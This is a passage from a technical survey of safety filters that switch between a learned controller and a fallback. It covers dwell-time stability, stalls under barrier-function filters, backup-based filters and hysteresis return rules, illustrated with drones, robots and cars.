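In the example, ln 2/0.02 ≈ 34.66 time units, or about five and a half turns. The hand-worked schedule switches every 3.14 time units on average, eleven times too often.

The chatter bound appears only in the factor μ^(N₀), which limits how far V can rise before the decay dominates, so it does not change the threshold. Hespanha and Morse prove that for stable linear controllers, some finite average dwell time is enough for stability, whatever the chatter bound.

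*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) applies the same calculation to choosing among controllers automatically. Its learning algorithm picks controllers at random, with probabilities based on their past performance, and keeps the probability of switching low. A low probability of switching does not by itself keep the state bounded, because several switches can still happen close together by chance. The algorithm therefore filters its choices to enforce a dwell time of more than log κ/log(1/ρ) steps, where κ limits how much a controller can initially amplify the state and ρ is the factor by which it then shrinks the state at each step.

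According to *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), a delay lowers the effective rate of decay, which raises the minimum dwell time the system needs between switches. In simulations where this minimum is 1.30 seconds without delay, it rises steadily as the delay grows. A dwell time that is safe on a fast test computer could therefore be too short on the actual machine.

### How much the threshold overstates

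For the Kloos and Majumdar pair, the threshold is almost exact. If the fallback repeatedly runs for 10.5π time units and the capable policy for 11.5π, the average time between switches is 34.56, only 0.3% below the threshold. The state completes whole turns plus the same damaging quarters as before, and the shrinkage over each cycle is slightly too weak to cancel the doubling, so the distance grows by a factor of 2·exp(−0.22π) ≈ 1.002 per cycle.

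Yet the schedule that overrides a quarter of a turn later converges quickly, even though it also switches eleven times too often to meet the theorem's condition. The theorem guarantees stability for every schedule that switches slowly enough, including the worst one. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a schedule that violates it may still be stable.

Poorly chosen Lyapunov functions can also make the bound loose. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) derives better dwell times than earlier methods for pairs of linear controllers with a two-dimensional state. This raises the question of whether better functions could always give a low enough threshold.

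In *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) consider systems in which, under every possible switching schedule, the state shrinks at a steady rate over time and each switch undoes at most a fixed amount of that progress. They prove that every such system has a set of Lyapunov functions with the decay and limited jumps that the average dwell-time theorem needs. So if a search among simple functions fails for such a system, the cause is the narrow search rather than the method.

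Della Rossa and Tanwani conjecture that every system that is stable under a given average dwell time, for each chatter bound, is of this kind, but the question remains open. Their result also concerns all schedules at once, so it does not provide a way to certify an individual schedule that happens to be stable.

They also show that a fixed dwell time can ensure stability when an average dwell time of the same length does not. Their example has two stable controllers that again turn the state clockwise. The system is stable if each controller runs for at least 2.1 time units before the next switch. But if one controller runs for a quarter of a turn (1.11 time units) and the other for three quarters (4.71), the state grows by about 10% per turn, even though the average dwell time is 2.91.

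The short stretch causes the instability, and only the average dwell-time rule permits it. Della Rossa and Tanwani calculate that an average dwell time above 5.47 is enough to keep this pair stable. The true threshold must lie between 2.91 and 5.47.

Overrides often follow the same uneven pattern, with a brief intervention and then a long stretch under the capable policy. An engineer who has tested a fixed dwell time therefore cannot allow short overrides just because the average dwell time stays the same.

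### A game against the takeover rule

A supervisor that must maintain an average dwell time can choose only when to return control to the capable policy, because the safety rule determines when the fallback takes over. Kloos and Majumdar treat this as a game in which an adversary chooses how many steps the capable policy runs before a takeover becomes necessary, and the supervisor then chooses how many steps the fallback runs. The supervisor wins if it can guarantee the required average dwell time whatever the adversary chooses.

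In the example, the threshold of 34.66 time units is 44.13 steps of π/4, rounded up to 45. Each cycle contains two switches, a takeover and a return, so it must last at least 90 steps on average. The simplest winning strategy always holds the fallback for 89 steps, so the cycle is long enough even if the adversary forces a takeover after a single step.

That strategy does not account for how long the capable policy ran. Kloos and Majumdar offer an adaptive one, which counts the steps of both controllers and returns control to the capable policy as early as the dwell-time limit allows. If the capable policy ran for 7 steps, the fallback eventually has to run for only 83 steps. The supervisor can calculate each waiting time from a few stored numbers, without a model of the machine at run time.

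With a chatter bound of 2, the adaptive strategy makes the example stable and keeps it safe, but it cuts the capable policy's share of the time from 75.4% to 6.3%.

The strategy causes little of that loss. The safety rule limits the capable policy to 7 steps in a row, and cycles last at least 90 steps on average. The capable policy can therefore run for at most 7/90 ≈ 0.078 of all steps under any strategy, and the adaptive strategy reaches about 80% of that maximum.

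But the ceiling applies only to strategies that respect the dwell-time limit, and this system allows a much better one. In four steps, the fallback moves the state through exactly half a turn, to the opposite side of the target and about 3% closer. V₁ has the same value at opposite points, so the half turn lowers V₁ slightly. V₁ also falls whenever the capable policy runs. A supervisor that held the fallback for exactly four steps after each takeover would therefore keep the system stable. The capable policy would run for the other four steps of each turn, or half the time.

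This rule gives the capable policy eight times as much of the run as the adaptive strategy does. It works only because the fallback's half turn is known precisely and the system is symmetric, and few real machines meet these conditions. Still, it shows how much of the capable policy's time is lost to guarding against schedules that the actual takeover rule would never produce.

Kloos and Majumdar also simulated a bicycle's steering, with a limit on the torque and a disturbance that periodically pushed the bicycle off balance. The capable policy was in control 71% to 82% of the time, which was more than 99% of the maximum that safety allowed. No run violated the torque limit.

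The dwell time in this test appears to be too short, which makes the result less reassuring. By the paper's printed equations, the slowest motion under the capable policy decays at a rate of about 1.06 per second. Its quadratic Lyapunov function can fall at most twice as fast, so λ is at most 2.1, but the calculation uses 17.9. With μ = 2.6, as in the paper, the threshold should be at least 0.45 seconds, not 0.027. The simulated bicycle did settle, but we can infer little from the high share about what would have been lost under a correctly calculated limit.

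### When the capable policy is not stable

The theorem assumes that each controller is stable on its own. This is reasonable for the upgrade problem, where engineers have already tested the new controller under normal conditions, but it is a much stronger assumption for an unverified neural network.

Jäger and colleagues add a dwell time to their delivery robot's return rule so that the fallback can stabilise the robot before the learned controller resumes. They acknowledge that the learned controller may destabilise the robot. In that case, the wait gives the robot a better starting point for the learned controller's next stretch, but the dwell-time theorem no longer guarantees that the whole process converges.

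There is a version of the theorem that allows unstable controllers, if the designer also limits how long they run. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, prove a converse result for this case too. Suppose V falls at rate λₛ under the fallback and rises at a rate of at most λᵤ under the capable policy, which runs for a fraction η of the time. The decay wins if

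(1 − η)λₛ > ηλᵤ + ln μ/τ.

With λₛ = λᵤ = 0.02, μ = 2 and an average of 69.3 time units between switches, offsetting the jumps takes half of the fallback's full decay rate. The condition becomes η < 1/4, so the capable policy must run for less than a quarter of the time. Without the jumps, the limit would be half.

An engineer still needs a model of the machine to bound how fast V can rise under the network. If a team learns the model from data, any error in the model carries over to the dwell time. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) bounds this error for linear systems with unknown dynamics, including when a fallback controller takes over after a switch.

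A dwell time does not make the system safe, even when both controllers are stable. Under the fallback alone, the state can't leave the region V₀ ≤ 4, a disc of radius 2. If the capable policy takes over at (0, −2), the state reaches nearly (−4, 0) within a quarter of a turn. This takes only one switch, and no dwell time after that switch prevents it.

*Stability of Switched Affine Systems* (2022) proves in general that if some fast schedule of switching between the controllers makes the state diverge, then no dwell time, however long, produces a non-trivial region that the state can never leave. A permitted schedule can start at any point in the region with either controller. If the region contained the state under every permitted schedule, it would also have to contain it under arbitrarily fast switching, because a fast schedule can be built by joining the beginnings of permitted ones.

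A dwell-time rule therefore needs a separate takeover rule that always has priority, as in Kloos and Majumdar's design. Their supervisor counts steps only to decide when to return control, and the safety rule can take control from the capable policy at any time.

### Controllers with different targets

The two controllers in all of these examples steer toward the same point, but real pairs often have different targets. A drone's fallback may make it hover in front of a wall, for example, while its network steers it toward a point closer to the wall. Veer and Poulakakis (2018) point out in *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances* that most of the literature on switching assumes a shared target.

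Suppose the fallback's hover point is at x = 0 and the network's target is at x = 1 metre. Each controller is stable on its own and moves the drone toward its target at a speed, in metres per second, equal to the remaining distance in metres. If they alternate every second, the drone settles into a swing between 0.27 and 0.73 metres. If they alternate every five seconds, it swings between 0.01 and 0.99 metres.

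When the two controllers have different targets, waiting longer between switches makes the oscillation larger, because the drone gets closer to one target before the next switch sends it back toward the other. Slow switching would bring the drone to rest if the controllers shared a target, but with different targets no dwell time can do so as long as the switching continues.

The average dwell-time theorem does not apply directly here because its condition on the jumps fails. With V₀ = x² for the fallback and V₁ = (x − 1)² for the network, V₀ is 0 and V₁ is 1 at x = 0, so no finite μ satisfies V₁ ≤ μV₀ there. Veer and Poulakakis apply the condition only outside a small region around each target. If the region extends 1 metre to each side, then μ = 4, and the switches must be at least 0.69 seconds apart on average. If it extends only 0.1 metres, then μ = 121, and the minimum average time between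 switches rises to 2.4 seconds.

The guarantee is also weaker. The state eventually enters and stays in a bounded set that contains both targets, but this set does not shrink to a point even without disturbances. The drone's swings therefore cannot keep growing, but they may never stop.

Such a bound sometimes holds without a dwell time. In the drone example, both controllers reduce errors in the same way and differ only in their targets, so the drone stays between the two targets however fast the controllers alternate. *Sufficient Stability Conditions for a Class of Switched Systems with Multiple Steady States* (2023) obtains a similar result for a two-dimensional system with three targets, where an earlier method required a minimum average dwell time.

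Baradaran and Teel describe more precisely where the state ends up. They consider an ideal case in which the switching counter never refills, so the system can switch at most N₀ times in total. The state then settles at one of the targets, and any remaining switch moves it to another. The targets and the paths the state takes between them form a set S. They prove that a system that keeps switching slowly enough ends up close to S, even with small disturbances. Their theorem doesn't calculate how slow the switching must be. *Dwell time for switched systems with multiple equilibria on a finite time-interval* (2017) derives a dwell time that keeps the state within any chosen distance of a similar set.

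The system can move far beyond both targets on its way from one to the other. In Baradaran and Teel's example, the targets are (−1.6, 20) and (3.9, 0.1), so their first coordinates differ by only 5.5. When the system leaves the first target for the second, its first coordinate rises to about 53 before coming back. Slow switching does not shorten this detour, because it gives the system time to complete it. Even if both targets are safe and switching is slow, a designer still has to check every path between them.

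## Boundary-hugging and getting stuck

An optimisation filter changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires, so in continuous time the executed action does not jump when the filter begins to intervene. But the underlying conflict between the network's commands and the safety constraint remains. If the network keeps steering the drone toward the wall, the filter cancels just enough of the command to keep the drone safe, and the drone ends up at the edge of the safe set, sometimes permanently.

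### The smallest correction in closed form

The usual analysis assumes that the machine obeys

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where u is the action and g describes how the action moves the state. Let F(x) be the motion that the capable policy's proposed action would produce. The filter adds the correction v that solves

minimise |v|² subject to ∇h(x)·(F(x) + g(x)v) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

With a single linear constraint, this problem has a closed-form solution. Define the margin

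m(x) = ∇h(x)·F(x) + α(h(x)),

which is negative when the proposed action breaks the barrier condition. Then

v = 0 if m ≥ 0, and v = −m·gᵀ∇h / |gᵀ∇h|² if m < 0.

Both formulas give zero at m = 0, which is why the action does not jump.

If the controller sets the machine's velocity directly, g is the identity, so the correction points along ∇h, straight away from the edge, and doesn't affect motion along the edge. The drone therefore keeps its full sideways speed of 0.6 m/s under the optimisation filter, compared with 0.2 m/s under rapid switching.

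### How fast the drone approaches the edge

The simplest choice for α is a straight line, α(h) = γh. If h is the drone's distance d from the edge, the barrier condition limits the drone's speed toward the edge to γd. When the network commands 1 m/s toward the edge, the filter does nothing until d falls to 1/γ, and from there the distance shrinks as exp(−γt). With γ = 1 per second the drone starts to slow a metre from the edge, and with γ = 5 it starts at 20 cm.

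In both cases the drone creeps up to the edge and stays there as long as the network keeps pushing it that way. A multi-step filter would slow the drone earlier but would not stop the network from pushing, and a learning agent may come to rely on the filter to hold it in place.

The edge is also the worst place for a modelling error. Suppose a draught that the filter's model leaves out moves the drone toward the wall at 0.1 m/s. Then

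dd/dt = −γd − 0.1,

and the drone comes to rest 0.1/γ metres beyond the edge, which is 10 cm for γ = 1 and 2 cm for γ = 5. In the middle of the room the same draught would do no harm.

A steeper α reduces this error but tolerates less delay. If commands take 0.2 seconds to reach the motors, the speed limit depends on the drone's distance from the edge 0.2 seconds earlier. By a standard result for delayed feedback, the drone overshoots the edge if γ is more than about 1.8 per second, and above 7.9 it oscillates around the edge indefinitely. As with a switching filter, the designer can instead move the edge inward, which leaves less usable space.

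### Where a robot stops for good

Hugging a wall is harmless if the drone can slide along it toward its target. Sometimes the filter cancels the whole command.

Suppose a point robot's controller sets its velocity directly. The goal is the origin, and the capable policy is u = −x, which alone would bring the robot there from anywhere. A disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). A robot that starts at (6, 0) heads straight for the disc, slows down as it gets close, and comes to rest at (4, 0), where it is safe but never reaches the goal.

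Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact condition for such stalls, which they call undesired equilibria. If the capable policy would not rest at x* by itself, the filtered system rests there exactly when

h(x*) = 0 and F(x*) = δ·g(x*)g(x*)ᵀ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0.

For the point robot, the second equation means that the policy pushes straight out of the safe set, with no sideways part left over.

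The first equation implies that this filter creates stalls only on the edge. At a standstill h does not change, so dh/dt = 0. While the filter intervenes, it holds dh/dt at exactly −α(h). Therefore α(h) = 0, which is true only at h = 0. Away from the edge, the system can rest only where the capable policy itself would rest.

Some other designs put a Lyapunov condition into the same optimisation so that it also pulls the system toward the goal. Mestres and colleagues note that these designs can create stalls inside the safe set too. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada had shown that such designs can stall even with a linear system and one convex obstacle (*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, 2020).

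For the disc, h = |x − c|² − 1 with c = (3, 0), so ∇h = 2(x − c) and the condition becomes

−x = 2δ(x − c).

Any solution must lie on the line through the goal and the disc's centre, which crosses the disc's edge at two points. At (4, 0) the gradient is (2, 0), and −(4, 0) = δ(2, 0) gives δ = −2, so the robot stalls. At (2, 0) the gradient is (−2, 0), and −(2, 0) = δ(−2, 0) gives δ = 1, but a stall requires a negative δ. The policy is already steering away from the disc there, so the filter does nothing and the robot continues to its goal.

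### Why some stalls attract

Now push the stalled robot a small distance y sideways along the disc. The surface is tilted there, so the filter's correction, which has size 4, gains a sideways part of about 4y that pushes the robot further from the axis. The policy pulls it back at speed y. Together,

dy/dt = 4y − y = 3y,

so the offset grows. At right angles to the surface, the robot still approaches the edge at rate γ. A resting point that attracts in one direction and repels in another is a saddle. Only a robot that starts exactly on the axis behind the disc gets stuck at this one. If it touches the disc a millionth of a degree away from the stall, it slides around and leaves the surface in about six seconds.

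The same reasoning covers other obstacles. Suppose the stall is a distance X from the goal, the obstacle's surface has radius of curvature r there, and the policy reduces sideways errors at rate k and forward errors at rate 1. Then

dy/dt = (X/r − k)·y.

The stall attracts nearby robots if k > X/r. The robot is therefore more likely to get trapped when the policy corrects sideways errors strongly or when the obstacle is blunt. For the disc at (3, 0), the threshold is k = 4.

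*Independence of Closed-Loop Equilibria and Stability* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) gives an example above the threshold, with a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0) and a policy with k = 5. The stall at (3, 0) has X/r = 3, so sideways offsets shrink at rate 2 and the stall is attracting. Two saddles at (2.5, ±0.87) bound the trap, and a robot that touches the disc between them slides to (3, 0) and stays there.

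On a flat wall, X/r is zero, so any sideways pull makes the stall point attract the robot. In a dent, the surface tilts the other way, and the correction itself pushes the robot back to the middle. Mestres and colleagues construct a peanut-shaped obstacle whose dent traps the robot whatever positive gains are chosen. They also describe a single-input system and an obstacle that traps it under every stabilising linear controller, though a nonlinear controller might avoid the trap.

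A convex safe set does not prevent traps either. In another of their examples, the robot must stay in a round room of radius 3.16 centred at (0, 2), with the goal at the origin. Without walls, the policy reaches the goal from any starting point, but by a roundabout path. At (3, 3), on the room's edge, it commands a velocity of (9, 3), which points straight at the wall. The robot stalls there, and nearby trajectories converge to the same point. An engineer cannot tell from the policy's convergence rate whether such a trap exists. For a disc-shaped obstacle and any two decay rates, Mestres and colleagues construct one controller with a trap and another with only a saddle.

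### Another barrier function leaves the stall in place

Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that all valid barrier functions h for a given safe set produce the same motion on its edge, so choosing a different one cannot remove a stall there. These functions are all zero on the edge, and their gradients there point in the same direction and differ only in length. If ∇h doubles in length, the margin m on the edge also doubles and |∇h|² quadruples, so the correction −m∇h/|∇h|² stays the same. The choice of α has no effect there either, because α(0) = 0.

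They also prove that choosing a different barrier function from a broad related class doesn't change whether a point is a trap or a saddle. It changes only the speed of approach at right angles to the edge.

The barrier function can still affect which starting points lead to the trap. Chen and colleagues (2024) simulated the disc at (2, 0) with two barrier functions, each with a shallow and a steep α. The three stalls were the same in all four cases. The steeper α enlarged the region from which the robot reached its goal with one barrier function but shrank it with the other, so they found no simple tuning rule.

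### How many stalls to expect

For systems with two state variables where every stall is either a trap or a saddle, Mestres and colleagues can relate the number of saddles to the number of traps without solving for the stalls. Around a single bounded obstacle, there is one more saddle than traps, so the total is odd. For example, the disc at (3, 0) has one saddle, and the disc at (2, 0) has two saddles and a trap. In a bounded room with no obstacle inside, there are equal numbers of each, so the total is even. The round room, for example, has a trap at (3, 3) and a saddle at about (3.16, 2.12).

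A room without obstacles may have no points where the robot stalls, but under a continuous controller, an obstacle always leaves some starting points from which the robot never reaches its goal. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points behind it and on the right from others, so there must be a starting point in between from which it does neither. At best, the obstacle creates a single saddle point, where the robot gets stuck from almost no starting points.

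The counting is harder with more state variables. For linear systems with a flat boundary, *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) relates the existence of stalls to whether the number of positive real eigenvalues of a certain matrix is odd or even.

### Safe paths that run away or go in circles

A filtered system can also satisfy its safety rule forever while moving further and further from its goal. Consider a cart with position p and velocity v, whose controller sets the acceleration, and suppose the safety rule is v ≥ p − 1. The cart must then move away from the goal at a speed of at least 1 m/s when p = 2 and at least 2 m/s when p = 3. Once p exceeds 1, every controller that satisfies the rule drives the cart away exponentially. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer inputs than state variables has some safe set with this defect.

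The cart's rule is artificial, but a similar problem arises for a car. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) models a filter that limits a test vehicle's sideslip to 2° on one side. Sideslip is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. The unfiltered car is stable at every speed. Below 12.9 m/s, the filtered car also returns to straight driving from every starting state.

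At 30 m/s, with γ = 2 per second and no initial sideslip, the car recovers only if it is initially turning at between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the filter keeps the sideslip within its limit by steering harder and harder, while the car rotates faster and faster. Without the filter, the car would have recovered, though its sideslip might have exceeded 2° on the way. The linear model shows where recovery fails but not what happens next, because it leaves out the loss of grip that a real car's tyres would eventually suffer.

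For linear systems with two state variables, one input and one flat constraint on which the input acts directly, Kiss and colleagues prove that the sign of one number, z, determines whether the filter can keep the system from reaching its goal. While the filter intervenes, it fixes how h changes, so the system is free to move only along the edge. This motion grows or shrinks at rate z, which depends on the machine and the constraint. If z is negative, the system reaches its goal from every start, whatever the slope of α. If z is positive, a saddle appears on the edge and some safe starts lead to runaway paths. For the car, z is −11.9 per second at 10 m/s and +43.8 per second at 30 m/s. An engineer can calculate z before installing the filter.

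Changing α helps with some of these problems. Mestres and colleagues prove that a steep enough linear α rules out limit cycles in systems with two state variables. If the edge of the safe set is bounded, like the outline of an obstacle, a steep enough α also ensures that every path starting in a chosen bounded region stays bounded. The second guarantee does not cover the car, whose constraint has an unbounded edge. But a steep α also makes the filter act late, which brings back the problem with delay.

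Mestres and colleagues describe a limit cycle in three dimensions that no choice of h or α removes, in which a robot circles forever on the far side of a ball-shaped obstacle. This loop is not much of a practical threat, because a robot slightly off it drifts away and either goes around the ball or stalls behind it.

Kiss and colleagues give an example with three state variables in which the motion is stable whether or not the filter is active. Yet every path they computed from outside a narrow region around the goal settled into a loop. Two stable parts also combined badly in the alternating controllers of Kloos and Majumdar, but this example has no jump in the action. When the capable policy was unstable, Kiss and colleagues also found chaotic motion that repeatedly touched the edge of the safe region without crossing it.

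### Removing traps and what it costs

The capable policy largely determines whether a stall point attracts the robot, so one remedy is to tune the policy with the filter in place. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulated the filtered robot from batches of 512 random starts and penalised its distance from the goal. They tuned the policy's gains, the slope of α and the weights on the correction, under a constraint that kept the policy stable without the filter throughout training.

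With a single round obstacle, the initial controller had a trap. After training, every simulated path reached the goal, and the paths suggested that one saddle remained, which is the best possible result. In a box with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three traps and one unstable stall. After training, only unstable stalls remained.

These results come from simulations of a point robot, and the finding that there are no traps depends on the paths the team sampled. The method needs a model of the machine and so far covers only linear systems with linear policies. To keep training manageable with several obstacles, the team merged them into one barrier function, which makes the safe set slightly smaller. Developers can still replace the capable policy without redoing the safety proof, but they then have to check again for traps.

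Others change the optimisation itself. Reis and colleagues extend the combined design to explicitly avoid stalls on the edge, and *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) presents another modified program. However, if the resulting controller is continuous and depends only on the current state, no such change can bring the robot around an obstacle from every starting point.

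A designer can also shrink the safe set to a region where the capable policy's Lyapunov function V is at most some constant c. Mestres and colleagues prove that the filter then never intervenes, so it cannot create a stall. For the robot with u = −x and the disc at (3, 0), the largest such region is a circle of radius 2 around the goal, so the robot can't use any of the free space outside it.

A small random push takes much less effort and is enough to free a robot from a saddle. At a trap, the push has to carry the robot past the nearest saddle. On the disc at (2, 0), the robot must travel 60 degrees around the surface without reversing, so it needs to store its direction.

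### Judging the capable policy by the fallback's manoeuvre

Filters that simulate the fallback can get a robot stuck in a different way. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three such filters. In all three, the simulated path must stay safe and end in a known safe state, such as a hover.

- **Backup CBF** simulates the fallback from the current state and applies a barrier condition to every point on that path. It executes the action closest to the proposed one that meets all these conditions, so the fallback itself never takes control.
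- **Model predictive shielding (MPS)** simulates the capable policy for one update interval and the fallback after that. If the path passes the test, the capable policy acts. Otherwise the fallback does.
- **gatekeeper** runs the same test for many switching times, up to a chosen horizon. The capable policy acts if the test succeeds for any switching time above zero.

Backup CBF and MPS evaluate the capable policy by whether the fallback could keep the robot safe if it took over now or one step later. They may therefore interrupt the capable policy even when letting it continue would be safe. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup".

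Suppose a robot needs eight seconds to cross a corridor from a side pocket to its goal, and a vehicle sweeps the whole corridor every ten seconds. The fallback returns the robot to the pocket. The robot sets off just after the vehicle has passed. Five seconds later, the vehicle is five seconds away, and the robot needs all of that time to get back. This is its last chance to return, so MPS sends it back, although the goal is three seconds ahead. The same thing happens on every attempt. With a horizon of at least three seconds, gatekeeper can verify that the robot will reach the goal in time, so it lets the robot continue. With a horizon of two seconds, gatekeeper would also turn the robot back.

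Kim and colleagues simulated a similar corridor, with an obstacle that fills its width and moves twice as fast as the robot can. They also simulated a highway where the car's own lane is clear, but the fallback changes lanes across another vehicle's path. These are averages over five runs:

| Filter | Corridor: capable policy unchanged | Corridor: goal reached | Corridor: computing time | Highway: capable policy unchanged |
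|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms | 60.8% |
| MPS | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms | 100% |

In the corridor, Backup CBF and MPS kept sending the robot back to the pocket. With gatekeeper, the robot hid there for the first pass and then drove to the goal. On the highway, all three filters got the car to its goal, but Backup CBF and MPS made it change lanes unnecessarily. Testing the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's computing time in the corridor to 1.30 ms.

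The ranking partly follows from the definitions. MPS tests one of the switching times that gatekeeper tests, so gatekeeper lets the capable policy act wherever MPS does. Kim and colleagues prove the same for Backup CBF, except possibly at the border of the region where Backup CBF does not intervene. The size of gatekeeper's advantage is less certain, since it comes from a few runs in two scenarios that favor looking further ahead. Dimitra Panagou, a co-author of the paper, also helped to develop gatekeeper.

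The longer look ahead also weakens the protection. After the fifth second in the corridor, the robot can no longer get back to the pocket before the vehicle arrives, so its safety depends on the capable policy driving to the goal as the simulation predicted. If the policy behaves differently, or a wheel slips, the fallback can't save the robot. MPS would have prevented this, because it allows an action only if the fallback can still take over at the next update.

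## Hysteresis and latches: when control should return

The chattering drone returns control to its network as soon as it is barely inside the takeover boundary, and the network's next command triggers another override. With hysteresis, the override starts at one threshold and ends only at a stricter one, so the drone has to cross the band between them before control can change again.

### How a band limits switching

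Let s be the safety margin, for example the drone's distance from a line it must not cross. The override starts when s falls to a and ends when s has risen to b, where b > a. Suppose s never changes faster than L under either controller. If an override runs from time t₀ to t₁, then

b − a = s(t₁) − s(t₀) ≤ L(t₁ − t₀),

so it lasts at least (b − a)/L. The next stretch under the capable policy lasts at least as long, because s has to fall from b back to a. With a 0.5 m band and L = 1 m/s, switches are at least half a second apart. The band therefore enforces a dwell time without a timer, and a wide enough band can meet the condition of the average dwell-time theorem.

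The argument needs a band of fixed width and a limit on L. The thresholds in Wintz and Sanfelice's example get closer together as the state grows, so they don't guarantee a minimum time. The guaranteed time is also shorter when the margin changes quickly. The braking drone's spare distance, s = d − v²/8, falls at a rate of 2v when the network accelerates the drone toward the wall. At a speed of 8 m/s, the spare distance falls at 16 m/s, so a 0.5 m band guarantees only about 0.03 seconds.

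In the same drone example, a hysteresis band can prevent the network from ever regaining control. The drone's spare distance s stays constant while it brakes at exactly 4 m/s², so if the fallback brakes and then hovers, s never rises from a to b. For control to return, the fallback has to move the drone away from the wall, or the designer has to choose a different release condition. Hysteresis is a latch that releases only when the quantity that triggered it reaches a stricter value.

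### The smallest useful band

Sensor noise uses up part of the band. If the measured margin can be wrong by up to n in either direction, the true margin may be as high as a + n when the override starts and as low as b − n when it ends. The guaranteed time shrinks to

(b − a − 2n)/L.

If measurement errors can reach 5 cm in either direction and the hysteresis band is 10 cm or less, noise alone can switch the controllers back and forth while the drone is stationary.

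Delay doesn't bring switches closer together, but it makes a narrow band pointless. If commands take a time τ to reach the motors, the drone overshoots both thresholds, and its swing is

(b − a) + (v₁ + v₀)τ,

where v₁ is its speed toward the wall and v₀ its speed away from it. At 1 m/s each way and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the drone already swings over 0.4 m every 0.8 seconds without a band. A 10 cm band lengthens the loop only to 1.0 second, while a 40 cm band doubles it to 1.6 seconds. Sampling sets a similar minimum. The sampled drone that zigzags between −2 and +3 cm would follow exactly the same path with a 1 cm band.

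Noise and delay also limit how low the band can start. The true margin may be n smaller than the sensor reading, and it falls by another v₁τ before the fallback takes effect, so a must be at least n + v₁τ, which is 25 cm in this example.

### Fast chattering becomes a slow loop

Hysteresis does not resolve a conflict between the network's goal and the safety boundary. Suppose the target lies behind the wall and the hysteresis band is 2 m wide. The network flies the drone toward the wall at 1 m/s, and the fallback backs it away at 0.5 m/s. The drone crosses the band in 2 seconds and takes 4 seconds to return. It repeats this 6-second cycle indefinitely, with the network in control one third of the time.

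For a band of width W,

cycle time = W/v₁ + W/v₀, and the capable policy's share = v₀/(v₁ + v₀).

The share of time the network is in charge does not depend on the band's width, W. With a band of 2 cm, each cycle takes 0.06 seconds and the network is still in charge for one third of it, as in Filippov's average. A wider band reduces strain on the motors and avoids the rapid reversals that disrupt the filter's model, but it does not bring the drone any closer to its target.

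Isolated overrides also waste more time when the band is wide. If a single gust triggers the fallback, the drone with the 2 m band loses about 6 seconds retreating and coming back, whereas with a 20 cm band it would lose 0.6 seconds.

The loop ends only if something is different on the next attempt. The fallback can leave the drone somewhere else, an engineer can change the policy, or the monitor can count overrides and stop returning control after a few failures.

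### Return rules for neural controllers

The rover in the Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues follows a rule of this kind. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², and the monitor acts every 0.1 seconds. Write l for the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle and v for the speed. The fallback takes over if, one step ahead,

l < 0.21 + v²/3.2,

which is 0.21 m at rest and 0.41 m at top speed. Control returns when

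l ≥ 0.41 + 0.08m.

The extra term is the distance the rover can cover in m steps. With m = 5, control returns at 0.81 m, so the band is at least 0.4 m wide and the rover needs at least five steps to cross it. Because the takeover test checks one step ahead, the rule guarantees four steps without a new override.

The return rule uses the braking distance from top speed, whatever the current speed. A rover that has just stopped 0.21 m from an obstacle therefore has to move another 0.6 m away. Its fallback turns to a random safe heading and drives until the return rule holds. The network then resumes from a different place, so it may avoid the slow loop.

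The rule has a drawback in tight spaces. In a corridor with 0.6 m of clearance on each side, the network may drive at full speed, but after one override it can't regain control until the rover has left the corridor.

Overrides occurred in 456 of 10,000 simulated runs. The fallback was in control for 70,974 steps in total, or about 156 per affected run, which is longer than the average run with the network alone (139 steps). These totals don't show how often control switched back and forth. Phan and colleagues report that the system's behaviour was not very sensitive to the exact return threshold.

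For an artificial pancreas, they used the rule that simulates the capable policy, with a horizon of 10 time units. The rule's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the patient model and applies only to the simulated policy. An earlier design they discuss avoids the second limitation by returning control only if the system would stay safe for two time steps under any controller. That rule keeps the fallback in charge longer because it also guards against actions the policy would never take.

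### A band that depends on the current rate

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, replace distance with a barrier certificate. This is a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and proves that the fallback keeps the system safe from any state where h is positive. With time steps of length η, control returns when

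h ≥ mη·|dh/dt|

and every state variable is far enough from its operating limits to stay within them for m steps under any action.

Dividing h by |dh/dt| gives the time until h reaches zero at its current rate, which must be at least m steps. The rule therefore uses the current rate instead of the worst-case rate L. If the fallback holds the system steady just inside the boundary, dh/dt is zero and the first condition holds for any positive h. The capable policy may then reduce h quickly, so the rule does not guarantee a minimum time between switches.

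Damare and colleagues call the rule a heuristic. They note that using the largest possible rate would guarantee m steps without a takeover but might leave the fallback in control longer than desired.

They also say that the return rule doesn't affect safety, but when that rule holds, their printed switching logic returns control to the capable policy without applying the takeover test to its proposed action. The rule based on the current rate does not meet Phan and colleagues' condition that the takeover and return tests never hold at the same time, so the first action after a return could be unsafe. Applying the takeover test before returning control would fix this.

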